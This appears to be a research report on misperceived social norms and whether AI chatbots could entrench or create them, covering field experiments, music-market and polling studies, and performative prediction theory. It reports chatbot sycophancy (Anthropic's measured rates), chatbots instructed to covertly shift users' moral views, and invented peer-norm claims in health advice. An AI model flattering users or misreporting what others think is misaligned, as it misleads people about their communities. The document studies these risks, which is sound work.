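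Bursztyn and Yang counted a guess as correct if it came within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this lenient rule, most respondents were right about only a fifth of the beliefs. For more than 30% of the beliefs, over three-quarters of respondents were wrong. The true prevalence of misperceptions is probably lower, as they acknowledge, because studies that find people well informed about one another are less likely to be published.

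The errors also lean heavily to one side. For about 80% of the beliefs, people who erred in the more common direction outnumbered those who erred in the other by at least three to two. For almost half, the ratio was above five to two. In the United States, more than 11 people overestimate the share of immigrants for each one who underestimates it. This imbalance matters more to this topic than the size of the errors, because errors in the same direction do not average out, even in a very large collection of text.

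Most of the 81 papers treat what respondents say about themselves as the truth about the group. Bursztyn and Yang point out that people may be franker about others than about themselves on stigmatized subjects, so their answers about others may be the more accurate ones. The Saudi list experiment rules this out for one topic, but few other topics have been checked this way.

Corrections moved beliefs in the intended direction in all but one case, and at least halfway to the truth in about 40% of the studies. No study pushed people past the truth. Anecdotes, training and other qualitative treatments tended to move beliefs further than statistics did, although only six studies used them and those studies differed in many other ways.

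Behaviour changed less. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang calculated a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people who would otherwise not have done something and did it because of the information:

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treated and untreated groups who show the behaviour, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group who received the information, and $y_0$ is the share who would have shown the behaviour anyway. In Riyadh, everyone in the treated group and nobody in the untreated group saw the results, so $e_T - e_C$ is 1. For sign-ups, the formula gives (32.0 − 23.5) ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 11%.

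Persuasion rates across studies ranged from 0% to 50%. About a third exceeded 10%, and the great majority of those came from studies that measured behaviour immediately after giving the information. Many of the studies that measured behaviour later found effects close to zero. For example, information about immigrants had a persuasion rate of 23% in the same sitting, while information about Italian politicians had a rate of 0.4% more than a week later.

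The evidence that effects fade is indirect, because hardly any study measured the same behaviour twice. The studies that measured behaviour after a delay were also more often about politics, where people may be harder to influence at any time. The Saudi experiment doesn't fit a pattern of fading either. The same formula gives about 11% for job applications months later, as high as for the sign-ups, though only 2% for employment.

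Another campus experiment also found a lasting effect. Schroeder and Prentice assigned first-year students at Princeton to discuss either how they misjudged each other's comfort with drinking or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less. This group's discussion and the Saudi sessions were both about people the participants knew or would keep meeting, which may be why the effects lasted. The two studies may also be well known because their effects lasted.

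### When a believed correction still fails

Research on climate change is fairly encouraging. The economist Peter Andre and colleagues found that Americans underestimate how many other Americans try to fight global warming and how many think people should. Telling people the real figures made them more willing to donate to a climate charity and more supportive of climate policy, and the effects were largest among those already sceptical about climate change.

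A similar correction in Mozambique during the COVID-19 pandemic had an average effect near zero. Allen and colleagues (2021) told households how widely their communities supported social distancing, which people had underestimated. They had reason to expect opposing reactions. Someone who hears that the neighbours are keeping their distance may conclude that the disease is serious and do the same, or may feel safe enough to go out. The effect was more favourable where there were more cases, so an average near zero can hide changes in both directions. The result also shows that people don't always follow the norm they perceive, especially when other people's efforts make their own less necessary. According to Bursztyn and Yang, a wish to look responsible also affected people's reports of their own distancing, which makes the true level of compliance harder to determine.

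Telling people what others privately think may also fail to change what they do, because someone deciding whether to break a norm cares about how others will react. A husband could learn that most of his neighbours privately approve of working wives and still expect them to gossip about his. On this view, people follow the norm because they expect others to enforce it, so a survey of private opinions would not change their behaviour.

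The Riyadh experiment is a partial answer to this objection. Each man saw the results on his own phone and could not know who else had seen them, so he had reason to think that other men still misjudged the norm and might still enforce it. Sign-ups rose anyway. But signing up for a website carries very little risk, and there was no detectable change in whether wives went out to work, which neighbours could easily observe. The objection may well hold for norms with harsher penalties.

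### True information and false information

All of these corrections were true, and Bursztyn and Yang say that studies in the field usually give people truthful information. They raise self-fulfilling misperceptions only as a question for future research. The two ways an AI system might entrench a norm depend on this evidence to different degrees.

If the system stalls a norm's decline, it leaves people believing what they already believed. A Saudi man who asked such a system about his neighbours and was told "about 60%" would be in much the same position as the men in Riyadh who saw no results. If he would otherwise have come across the true figure, the difference between the two columns of the table is a rough estimate of the false answer's effect. Experiments with true information are therefore good evidence about stalling, because they compare people who receive the correction with people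 who don't.

To make a misperceived norm come true, the system also has to change people's conduct, or keep them conforming, until the false figure is accurate. At first, a false figure should influence people about as much as a true one if they trust it equally, because the man who reads "87%" cannot check it on the spot. When he later talks to his friends, they will support the figure if it is true and should contradict it if it is false.

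In a 2020 Saudi survey, men who very rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives underestimated support for it by 40 points on average, while those who discussed it very often underestimated it by 4. Conversation may correct the misperception, but Bursztyn and colleagues caution that the causation could run either way, because men who expect disapproval may avoid the subject. If both are true, a false report of other people's views can persist because it discourages the conversations that would expose it.

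The Riyadh data include a small test of how men respond to discouraging news. Men who had overestimated support learnt that it was lower than they thought, and their sign-ups hardly changed. But average support was 87%, so their guesses could not have been far above the truth, and they still learnt that nearly everyone approved. We can therefore infer little about what a man would do if he heard, falsely, that most of his neighbours object.

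### Popularity that researchers made up

Studies of online ratings and music provide more direct evidence, because the researchers could falsify how popular an item appeared. However, music is a less sensitive subject than marriage or drinking.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes one such experiment, in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly sorted over 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit into three groups. They gave comments in one group a single fake up-vote when they were posted, gave those in another a single fake down-vote, and left the rest alone. Comments with the fake up-vote went on to attract more up-votes. Comments with the fake down-vote drew more down-votes but also more up-votes, perhaps because users stepped in to defend them, and ended no worse off than the untouched comments.

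This asymmetry would be reassuring in Saudi Arabia, where people mistakenly expect disapproval, and worrying on a campus where students mistakenly believe that others approve of heavy drinking. But defending an unpopular opinion under one's own name is harder than defending a stranger's comment with one anonymous click, so false disapproval could last longer among neighbours than it did on the website.

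Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, falsified popularity on a much larger scale. They ran an online "music market" in which 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. In earlier studies of such markets, participants could see how many times others had downloaded each song. Salganik and Watts inverted this information, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular and vice versa. They then stopped interfering and observed whether later participants' choices would make the false ranking real.

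When participants saw an inverted popularity ranking, the false ranking became self-fulfilling for most songs. Songs that people wrongly believed to be popular earned real downloads and became popular. The very best songs, however, recovered in the long run despite starting at the bottom. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall when the ranking was false, presumably because it steered them towards music they liked less.

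The result is the best experimental evidence that a false report of what others prefer can come true. It also suggests a limit, since strong private preferences eventually outweighed the false ranking. Whether norms resemble the majority of songs or the few that recovered depends on how the false ranking worked. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) offers related evidence from a reanalysis of an earlier experiment of this type, with 14,000 users and no inverted ranking. It examined listening and downloading separately, and found that a song's popularity affected whether users listened to it but made no material difference to whether they downloaded it after listening.

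Krumme and colleagues found what this report calls conduct without internalisation. Popular songs got more downloads because more people tried them, but their popularity did not make people like them more. A false ranking can therefore come to describe accurately what people download, while remaining wrong about what they would choose if they had heard every song.

How far this carries over to norms is debatable, and the effect could be weaker or stronger. Nobody arrives at a music site with an opinion about an unknown band, but most adults already have one about drinking or women's work, which should make a false report about norms less effective. On the other hand, the songs recovered because people could tell whether they liked a song by listening to it. Students who dislike heavy drinking already know their own view but not how many others share it, and going to another party will not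 tell them if everyone there is hiding the same misgivings.

The downloads were also anonymous. Krumme and colleagues concluded that popularity influenced people by giving them information, with no pressure to conform. A man whose wife works outside the home has to consider both the information and the pressure. The pressure would add to whatever effect the information has, and it acts on the people whose dissent would otherwise reveal that the report was false.

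*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* also gives dissenters a central role. Many people may choose whatever appears most popular, but if a substantial number choose what they think best, their visible choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option can rise from a small minority into the lead. Suppose 70% of listeners prefer song B, but a music site shows song A far ahead. If a fifth of listeners pick the leader and the rest follow their own taste, B receives 56% of new downloads and should eventually overtake A. If half pick the leader, B receives only 35% and stays behind. A false ranking lasts longer when more people copy it, and hiding a preference has the same effect as copying because it does nothing to correct the count.

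### Misleading polls

An opinion poll is closer to a norm than a download count is, because it reports what people think. The tendency to side with whatever a poll shows to be ahead is called the bandwagon effect. *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* (Rothschild and Malhotra, 2014) tested for it in an online experiment and found that people who read that a public policy had more support became more supportive of it themselves. If that change lasts, it is internalisation, which neither the Saudi experiment nor the music market demonstrated. But participants answered moments after seeing the poll, when Bursztyn and Yang's work suggests the effect would be largest, and the poll may have changed what they were willing to say more than what they thought.

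A poll can also mislead without being false. Before American elections for state governor, Gerber and colleagues showed some voters a poll that indicated a close race and others a poll that did not. Both polls were real, but the researchers had selected them to give different impressions. Voters who saw the close poll expected a closer race, but they were no more likely to vote, either in the original experiment in 2010 or in a much larger one in 2014.

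This tests turnout, not the bandwagon effect, but it is a useful contrast to the music market because it tracks whether a misleading impression changes an act that matters to people. The voters believed what they read, and it did not affect their turnout. Whether people vote depends largely on habit and duty, and little on what their neighbours think of the candidates. Drinking at a party or sending one's wife out to work happens in front of the people whose opinions are in question, so a false report of those opinions has more scope to change behaviour.

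## Do people treat an AI system's answer as evidence of what others think?

The polls and download counts in those experiments were clearly presented as evidence of what other people preferred. A chatbot's answer is often more ambiguous. "That's completely normal" could be information about other people, advice, or reassurance. Such an answer can sustain a misperceived norm only if people ask about norms and read the reply as information about each other. The data on how people use chatbots are fairly good, and several experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions, but hardly anyone has checked whether users change their beliefs about other people.

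### How often people ask

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September and October 2026, up from about 700 million in July 2025, according to company figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google put monthly users of its Gemini app at a billion in August 2026, and that Meta claimed over a billion a month for its own assistant in autumn 2025. Weekly and monthly counts are not comparable, and many people presumably use more than one of these systems.

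Most of this use has nothing to do with norms. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, which classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as requests to carry out a task, and 11% as expressing something. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that only 1.9% of messages in the study concerned relationships and personal reflection. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still about 48 million daily.

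Looking at personal advice more broadly, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The figure is based on about 639,000 conversations with different users, drawn from a sample of a million from March and April 2026. Health made up 27% of the requests for advice, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The remaining quarter was split among several other categories, two of which were ethics and spirituality. Only 22% of people mentioned also having turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources, though more may have done so without saying.

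Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many people ask what is normal or right. Anthropic counted questions like "Should I...?" but excluded general requests for opinions, so it may have left out questions like "Is it normal to...?", which are more directly about norms. OpenAI (2026) sorts messages into categories such as practical guidance, seeking information and self-expression, and a question about whether heavy drinking is normal could fall into any of them.

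Such questions can also come at the end of a conversation that seems to be about something else. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, from December 2022 to February 2026. The share in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth. One of the researchers read 100 of these conversations from each country, and nearly all also contained a request. For example, a user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. The question concerns an injunctive norm, but a researcher counting topics would probably classify the conversation under relationships. The participants were people who do paid tasks online, and two-thirds were men, so the shares may not hold for these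 countries as a whole.

People seem to approach these systems much as they would an adviser. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users most often placed ChatGPT in the role of adviser or assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than those about translation or making images. By the time someone asks whether other people would mind something, the conversation may already contain strong clues about the answer they hope for.

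### Argument, authority and reported opinion

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether she should worry about how much people on her campus drink. It might give her reasons not to worry, such as that many people drink less after they graduate. It might just tell her there is nothing to worry about, which she may accept because she thinks the system is knowledgeable. Or it might tell her that most students are comfortable with the drinking. Only the last answer is a claim about what other students think. The first two can still change her own view and what she tells her friends, which may then change their impression of campus opinion.

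These influences are hard to separate. If a student knows that the model learnt from an enormous amount of other people's writing, she may take even "it's fine" as a summary of what people think. She may also dismiss "most students are comfortable with it" as filler. The wording alone doesn't show how she interpreted the answer, so researchers would have to ask her what she now believes about other students.

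In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) varied the support a chatbot cited for its advice while keeping the advice the same. In August 2024 they interviewed 61 community health workers, known as ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan. The workers saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a question about their job, and said whether they would follow the advice. One version was neutral, and the others cited the share of local ASHAs who did the same, a story about a fellow ASHA, or health department guidelines. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong.

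Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine. Others were contested, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a clinic but her family objects. The correct answer to that question is to keep counselling the family. The wrong answer that cited peers included a made-up claim that 81% of ASHAs in the worker's area accept the family's decision and stop counselling. This example is quite close to the case this section is about, because the chatbot invented a norm among the worker's real colleagues.

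| How the chatbot framed its advice | Would follow wrong advice, routine question | Would follow wrong advice, contested question | Would follow correct advice, contested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55.6% | 53.3% | 85.7% |
| Share of local ASHAs | 57.1% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 90.0% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Health department guidelines | 9.1% | 7.1% | 88.9% |

Citing a share of peers did not change how often workers accepted wrong advice on routine questions, where they mostly knew the answer. On contested questions, it raised acceptance of wrong advice from 53.3% to 80.0% but lowered acceptance of correct advice. Each percentage is based on only about 15 answers, so the pattern could be partly chance. The false figures may also have been more believable. For example, a worker who has often given up on a stubborn family may easily believe that 81% of her colleagues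 do too.

Stories about a single colleague were more persuasive than percentages, much as Bursztyn and Yang found for anecdotes used to correct misperceptions. One worker who had been unsure what to do said that if another ASHA did it, "then I believe it must be right". She also said that she was new to the job, met other ASHAs only once a month and didn't yet know all of those in her area. She therefore had little chance to check the chatbot's claims about them.

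The official tone of the advice made workers more careful rather than less. Several told the researchers that it made them slow down and compare the advice with their training, which is how they spotted the mistakes.

The study measured whether workers would follow the advice, not what they came to believe about their colleagues. None of the workers had used a chatbot of this kind before, and the mock-ups were single replies written by the researchers. Wadhwa and colleagues cite a review of 89 randomised trials in which norm messages sent by text, poster or print had almost no effect on average. They suggest that a conversation may make such messages feel more personal, but this is a guess, because nobody in their study had a conversation.

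### Opinions that change after a conversation

Other experiments measure people's own opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed eight of these scenarios with a chatbot, speaking aloud and reading its replies.

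In four of the discussions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. In the other four, a different chatbot discussed only topics unrelated to morality. Participants rated the scenarios again right afterwards, and 47 of them rated them once more 14 to 16 days later.

Among these 47, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the chatbot argued for leniency, and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 participants for whom it argued for strictness on some scenarios, ratings of those scenarios rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and were 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control scenarios barely changed. The safer reading is that the chatbot's effects lasted over the two weeks. The paper's abstract describes them as growing, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings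 were not statistically significant.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design because extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again, even if nothing happens in between. The control scenarios started with a mixture of high and low ratings, averaging around 5.5, so this drift would largely cancel out in them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as an explanation for the results. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice an attempt at persuasion without finding it especially convincing.

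This experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to change people's minds, which is different from what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot for advice. It also measured only private opinion, so a participant who became more lenient towards nepotism may not have changed their view of what other people in Hong Kong think of it.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) has a larger sample of 4,088 conversations between people and a language model, covering 65 policy questions. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on the other. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show how far average opinion moved. Changes in opposite directions both add to them, as does the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice.

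People don't accept whatever a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People rarely adopted the badly justified advice, so the quality of the argument seems to matter as well as the system's authority. However, Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

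Writing assistants, which suggest wording as a person types, can influence people's opinions without discussing the topic with them. Teng and colleagues cite research in which biased assistants subtly shifted users' attitudes to social issues, even when the researchers had warned those users about the bias. An assistant can also affect what other people think the norm is before the writer's own opinion has changed. For example, if a student accepts a suggested sentence about how much fun the party was, her friends will read it as her view.

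### Norms about using chatbots

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations, and another's used a survey that participants had filled in beforehand. The control group's chatbot had no personal information and no record of earlier conversations.

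After the five days, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek advice from chatbots (by 0.17 points on the study's scale), seek care (0.45) or friendship (0.47) from them, and share intimate information with them (0.74). Personalisation does not seem to have caused this. The control group ended up more accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the groups with personalised chatbots, by 0.22 and 0.15 points after adjusting for where each group started.

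Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much attitudes would have changed without one. Repeated questioning may have made some participants more accepting, and those who disliked the experience may have dropped out. As in the Hong Kong study, the questions were about what participants themselves found acceptable. Someone can become happier to confide in a chatbot while still believing that most people would find it odd.

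A different result may matter more for misperceived norms. After the study, the control group and the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before, but the group whose chatbot used the survey was not. If conversation helps to correct misperceptions, as the 2020 Saudi survey suggested it might, people who ask a chatbot instead of other people may correct fewer of their own. However, Akbulut and colleagues measured how comfortable people felt asking, not how often they asked.

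### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to have asked users what they think other people believe, given them an AI system's answer, and then asked again. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used part of this design. Participants read three Reddit comments on topics such as weight-loss drugs, then rated their own position and judged the general public's. A version that replaced the comments with a chatbot's answer, and asked about the public's position both before and after, would come close to the missing experiment.

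When the answer contains a figure, the result can have a simple measure:

$$w = \frac{\text{estimate after} - \text{estimate before}}{\text{chatbot's figure} - \text{estimate before}}$$

A student who thinks that 65% of others approve of heavy drinking, reads that 50% do, and changes her estimate to 59% has a *w* of 0.4. A value of 0 means she ignored the answer, and 1 means she adopted it.

Most answers contain no figure, so the experiment should also compare different wordings of the same advice. One group could read only reasons, another only a verdict, and another a claim about what most students think. If the verdict alone also changes estimates of campus opinion, people are treating the advice as evidence of what others think. Another group could see the same words attributed to a fellow student, to test whether the AI system has more influence than a peer. The experiment should pay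 participants for accurate estimates, as the one in Riyadh did, and ask what they would be willing to say in public. It should also repeat the questions some weeks later, since the effects of information about others often look smaller by then.

### When the chatbot agrees with everyone

An AI system could give everyone the same mistaken report of what others think. A sycophantic system could instead tell each user that others share their opinion, whatever that opinion is.

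Anthropic used a version of Claude to grade the guidance conversations in its 2026 sample, and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations of this kind. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 continue real conversations that had already gone wrong, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often in relationship guidance. These rates measure agreement with the user, and Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude told people that most others would agree with them.

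On the imaginary campus, this kind of agreement could do some good. Suppose again that 30% of students approve of heavy drinking, but everyone believes that 60% do. Each student tells a chatbot what they think, and its agreement moves their estimate 20 points toward their own view. The 70% who disapprove now estimate approval at 40%, and the 30% who approve estimate it at 80%. The average estimate falls from 60% to 52%, closer to the true 30%, because more students disapprove than approve.

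More generally, flattering everyone equally moves the average estimate towards the side that is in the majority. Under pluralistic ignorance, that side often thinks it is outnumbered. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore weaken pluralistic ignorance without any information about what students think. But it also increases false consensus, since the estimates of students who approve of heavy drinking are now off by 50 points rather than 30.

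This depends on dissenters telling the chatbot what they really think. They may well do so. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite earlier research in which people in some settings disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person. But a student who asks a neutral question, such as whether heavy drinking is normal at university, gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with, so she gets its default answer, which may be the perceived norm. Students who worry most about being unusual may also be the most careful to word their questions neutrally.

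It also depends on how much users notice a chatbot adapting to their views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people exchanged opinions with a chatbot over several turns, then reported how far its position had moved towards theirs. They noticed some movement, but much less than the researchers had measured. The paper concludes that more than half of participants saw the chatbot as sycophantic, but that figure includes everyone who chose the neutral midpoint, and the average ratings were slightly below it. A user who doesn't notice that the chatbot has moved towards her view could mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

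Even an accurate reassurance can mislead students about how common their view is. A chatbot can truthfully tell almost any student that many others feel the same way, because on a campus of 10,000, a view that only 5% hold has 500 supporters. The missing experiment could also test whether students take "many" to mean "most".

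## When does a false report of opinion become true?

If a chatbot misreports campus opinion and students believe it, the report may stay false, or students may adjust to it until it is accurate. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the second outcome, in which a false account of a situation leads people to behave in ways that make it true. His example is an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, which alarms others, and the bank collapses. Merton contrasted this with forecasts of Halley's comet, which do not affect the comet.

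Merton was mainly interested in race. White trade unionists of his time kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers were out of a job and shut out of the unions, so many took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists then cited this as proof that they had been right. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. He called the general pattern a "reign of error" because whoever makes the false claim can always cite later events as proof of it.

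In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives a stricter definition. The belief must cause behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved must wrongly assume that the facts came first and the belief merely reflected them. British drivers keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also proposes a counterfactual test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

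Some famous examples do badly on this test. Biggs suspects that white Americans' belief in Black inferiority was more an excuse for discrimination than its cause, in which case changing the belief alone would have changed little. Bank runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail, even in the Chicago panic where Merton set his parable. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their confidence in the solvent ones. Teachers' expectations affect pupils' test results only modestly. Under the best experimental conditions, 63% of pupils whose teachers had been led to expect great things scored above the median of the other pupils, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The effects also seem to shrink in later years, and most teachers' expectations are accurate to begin with.

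A false belief therefore has to survive contrary information long enough to come true. The large depositors at the solvent banks had that information, but under pluralistic ignorance hardly anyone does, because each student knows only her own misgivings.

### Can a published forecast be correct?

Before Merton wrote, the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasts influence the events they describe and that this necessarily invalidates them (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). A forecaster could try to allow for the public's reaction, but the public would react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end.

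Two papers answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can cause a bandwagon effect or the reverse, an underdog effect that draws voters to the candidate who is behind. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their shared argument. If $P$ is the published forecast and $R(P)$ is what happens once people have read it, then a correct forecast is one for which

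$$R(P^*) = P^*$$

Some forecast will match the outcome it produces whenever the outcome is bounded and changes continuously with the forecast. A vote share, for instance, can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. A graph of the outcome against the forecast therefore starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 100, so if it has no gaps, it must meet the line where the two are equal.

Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50% in a published forecast adds a fifth of a point to her vote. A forecast of 52% would then produce a result of 52.4%, and publishing 52.4% instead would produce 52.48%. Further adjustments bring the forecast closer to 52.5%, which would be correct when published. If voters favoured the underdog to the same degree, the correct forecast would be 51.7%. Grunberg and Modigliani later complained, in *Reflexive Prediction*,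 that a critic who began from the endless regress of such adjustments had misunderstood their theorem.

The theorem establishes only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera objects that to calculate it, the forecaster would have to know exactly how the public will react, including how many people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a fuller model of an economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. By contrast, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data. But he also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

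Palacio-Vera's own model helps to explain why accuracy might matter so little. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a significant share of a group are hermits, a public forecast can be correct only if the forecaster could also have made a correct one in private. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster mainly needs credibility. People who follow norms behave more like trackers, so the later accuracy of a statement about a norm is weak evidence that it was accurate when first made.

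### When a model retrains on its own effects

The forecasters of 1954 had to work out the public's reaction in advance. Developers of AI systems can instead release a model, see what data come back, and train it again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when this cycle repeats. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

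Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results when people use that model. A loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a piece of data $Z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

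$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity. It takes the data produced under the current model, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, compares every candidate model $\varphi$ on them, and keeps the one that fits best:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\bigl[\ell(Z;\varphi)\bigr]$$

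A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, because that model is already the best fit to the data that its use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, with numbers chosen for convenience, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles at a forecast of 72.2%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast does better because it makes the coin slightly more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

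In practice, developers who keep retraining a model are moving toward stability, whether or not they know the concept. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that one can test a model for stability by retraining it on the data it brings about, while testing for optimality requires comparing it with every other possible model on the data that each would bring about.

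Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, is how much the data can change for a given change in the model. The smoothness, $\beta$, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. The strong convexity, $\gamma$, is how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model, and so how firmly the data pin that model down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

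$$\frac{\varepsilon \beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

If two developers start from different models, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the models by at most this ratio. When the ratio is below 1, both developers end up with the same model.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 if it predicts less. A model that retrains on the latest outcome swings between 0 and 1 forever. The researchers also simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to get better scores from a bank's model. They started with real applicant data but had to assume how applicants would react. Nobody has measured the distribution map for opinions about drinking either.

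### An illustration with invented numbers

The mathematics is easier to follow with an example, and the numbers in this one are purely illustrative. Take the imaginary campus again, where 70% of students privately disapprove of heavy drinking, and call them supporters of calmer parties. (The letters below have new meanings.) Private support is $v = 0.70$. A share $f = 0.20$ of the supporters always say what they think. The rest speak up in proportion to perceived support, $p$, so if they believe that 60% of students agree with them, 60% of them speak. The share of all students who express support is then

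$$e = v\,\bigl(f + (1-f)\,p\bigr)$$

Students form their impression partly from a model's report, $m$, to which they give a weight $a$, and partly from direct knowledge of each other, which is assumed to be accurate:

$$p = a\,m + (1-a)\,v$$

Each time developers retrain the model, it learns expressed support, so the new $m$ equals the latest $e$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.14 + 0.392\,(1-a) + 0.56\,a\,m$$

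Before there is a chatbot, students know that 70% of them want calmer parties, and 53.2% of all students say they do. The first model therefore reports 53.2%. If students give its report half the weight ($a = 0.5$), expressed support drops to 48.5%. The second model reports 48.5%, and expressed support drops to 47.2%. After a few more rounds, it settles at 46.7%.

| Weight students give the model's report | Private support | Expressed support, and the settled model's report | Perceived support |
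|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 53% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 36% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 32% | 32% |

Once the weight passes about 0.71, students believe supporters are in the minority. At 0.9, they think about 60% of the campus is fine with heavy drinking, although only 30% is.

Suppose the model's loss is the squared error in predicting whether a randomly chosen student expresses support. Then $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the ratio in Perdomo and colleagues' condition equals the sensitivity, which is the slope of the retraining formula, $0.56a$. This slope can't exceed 0.56, so the condition holds and retraining always converges.

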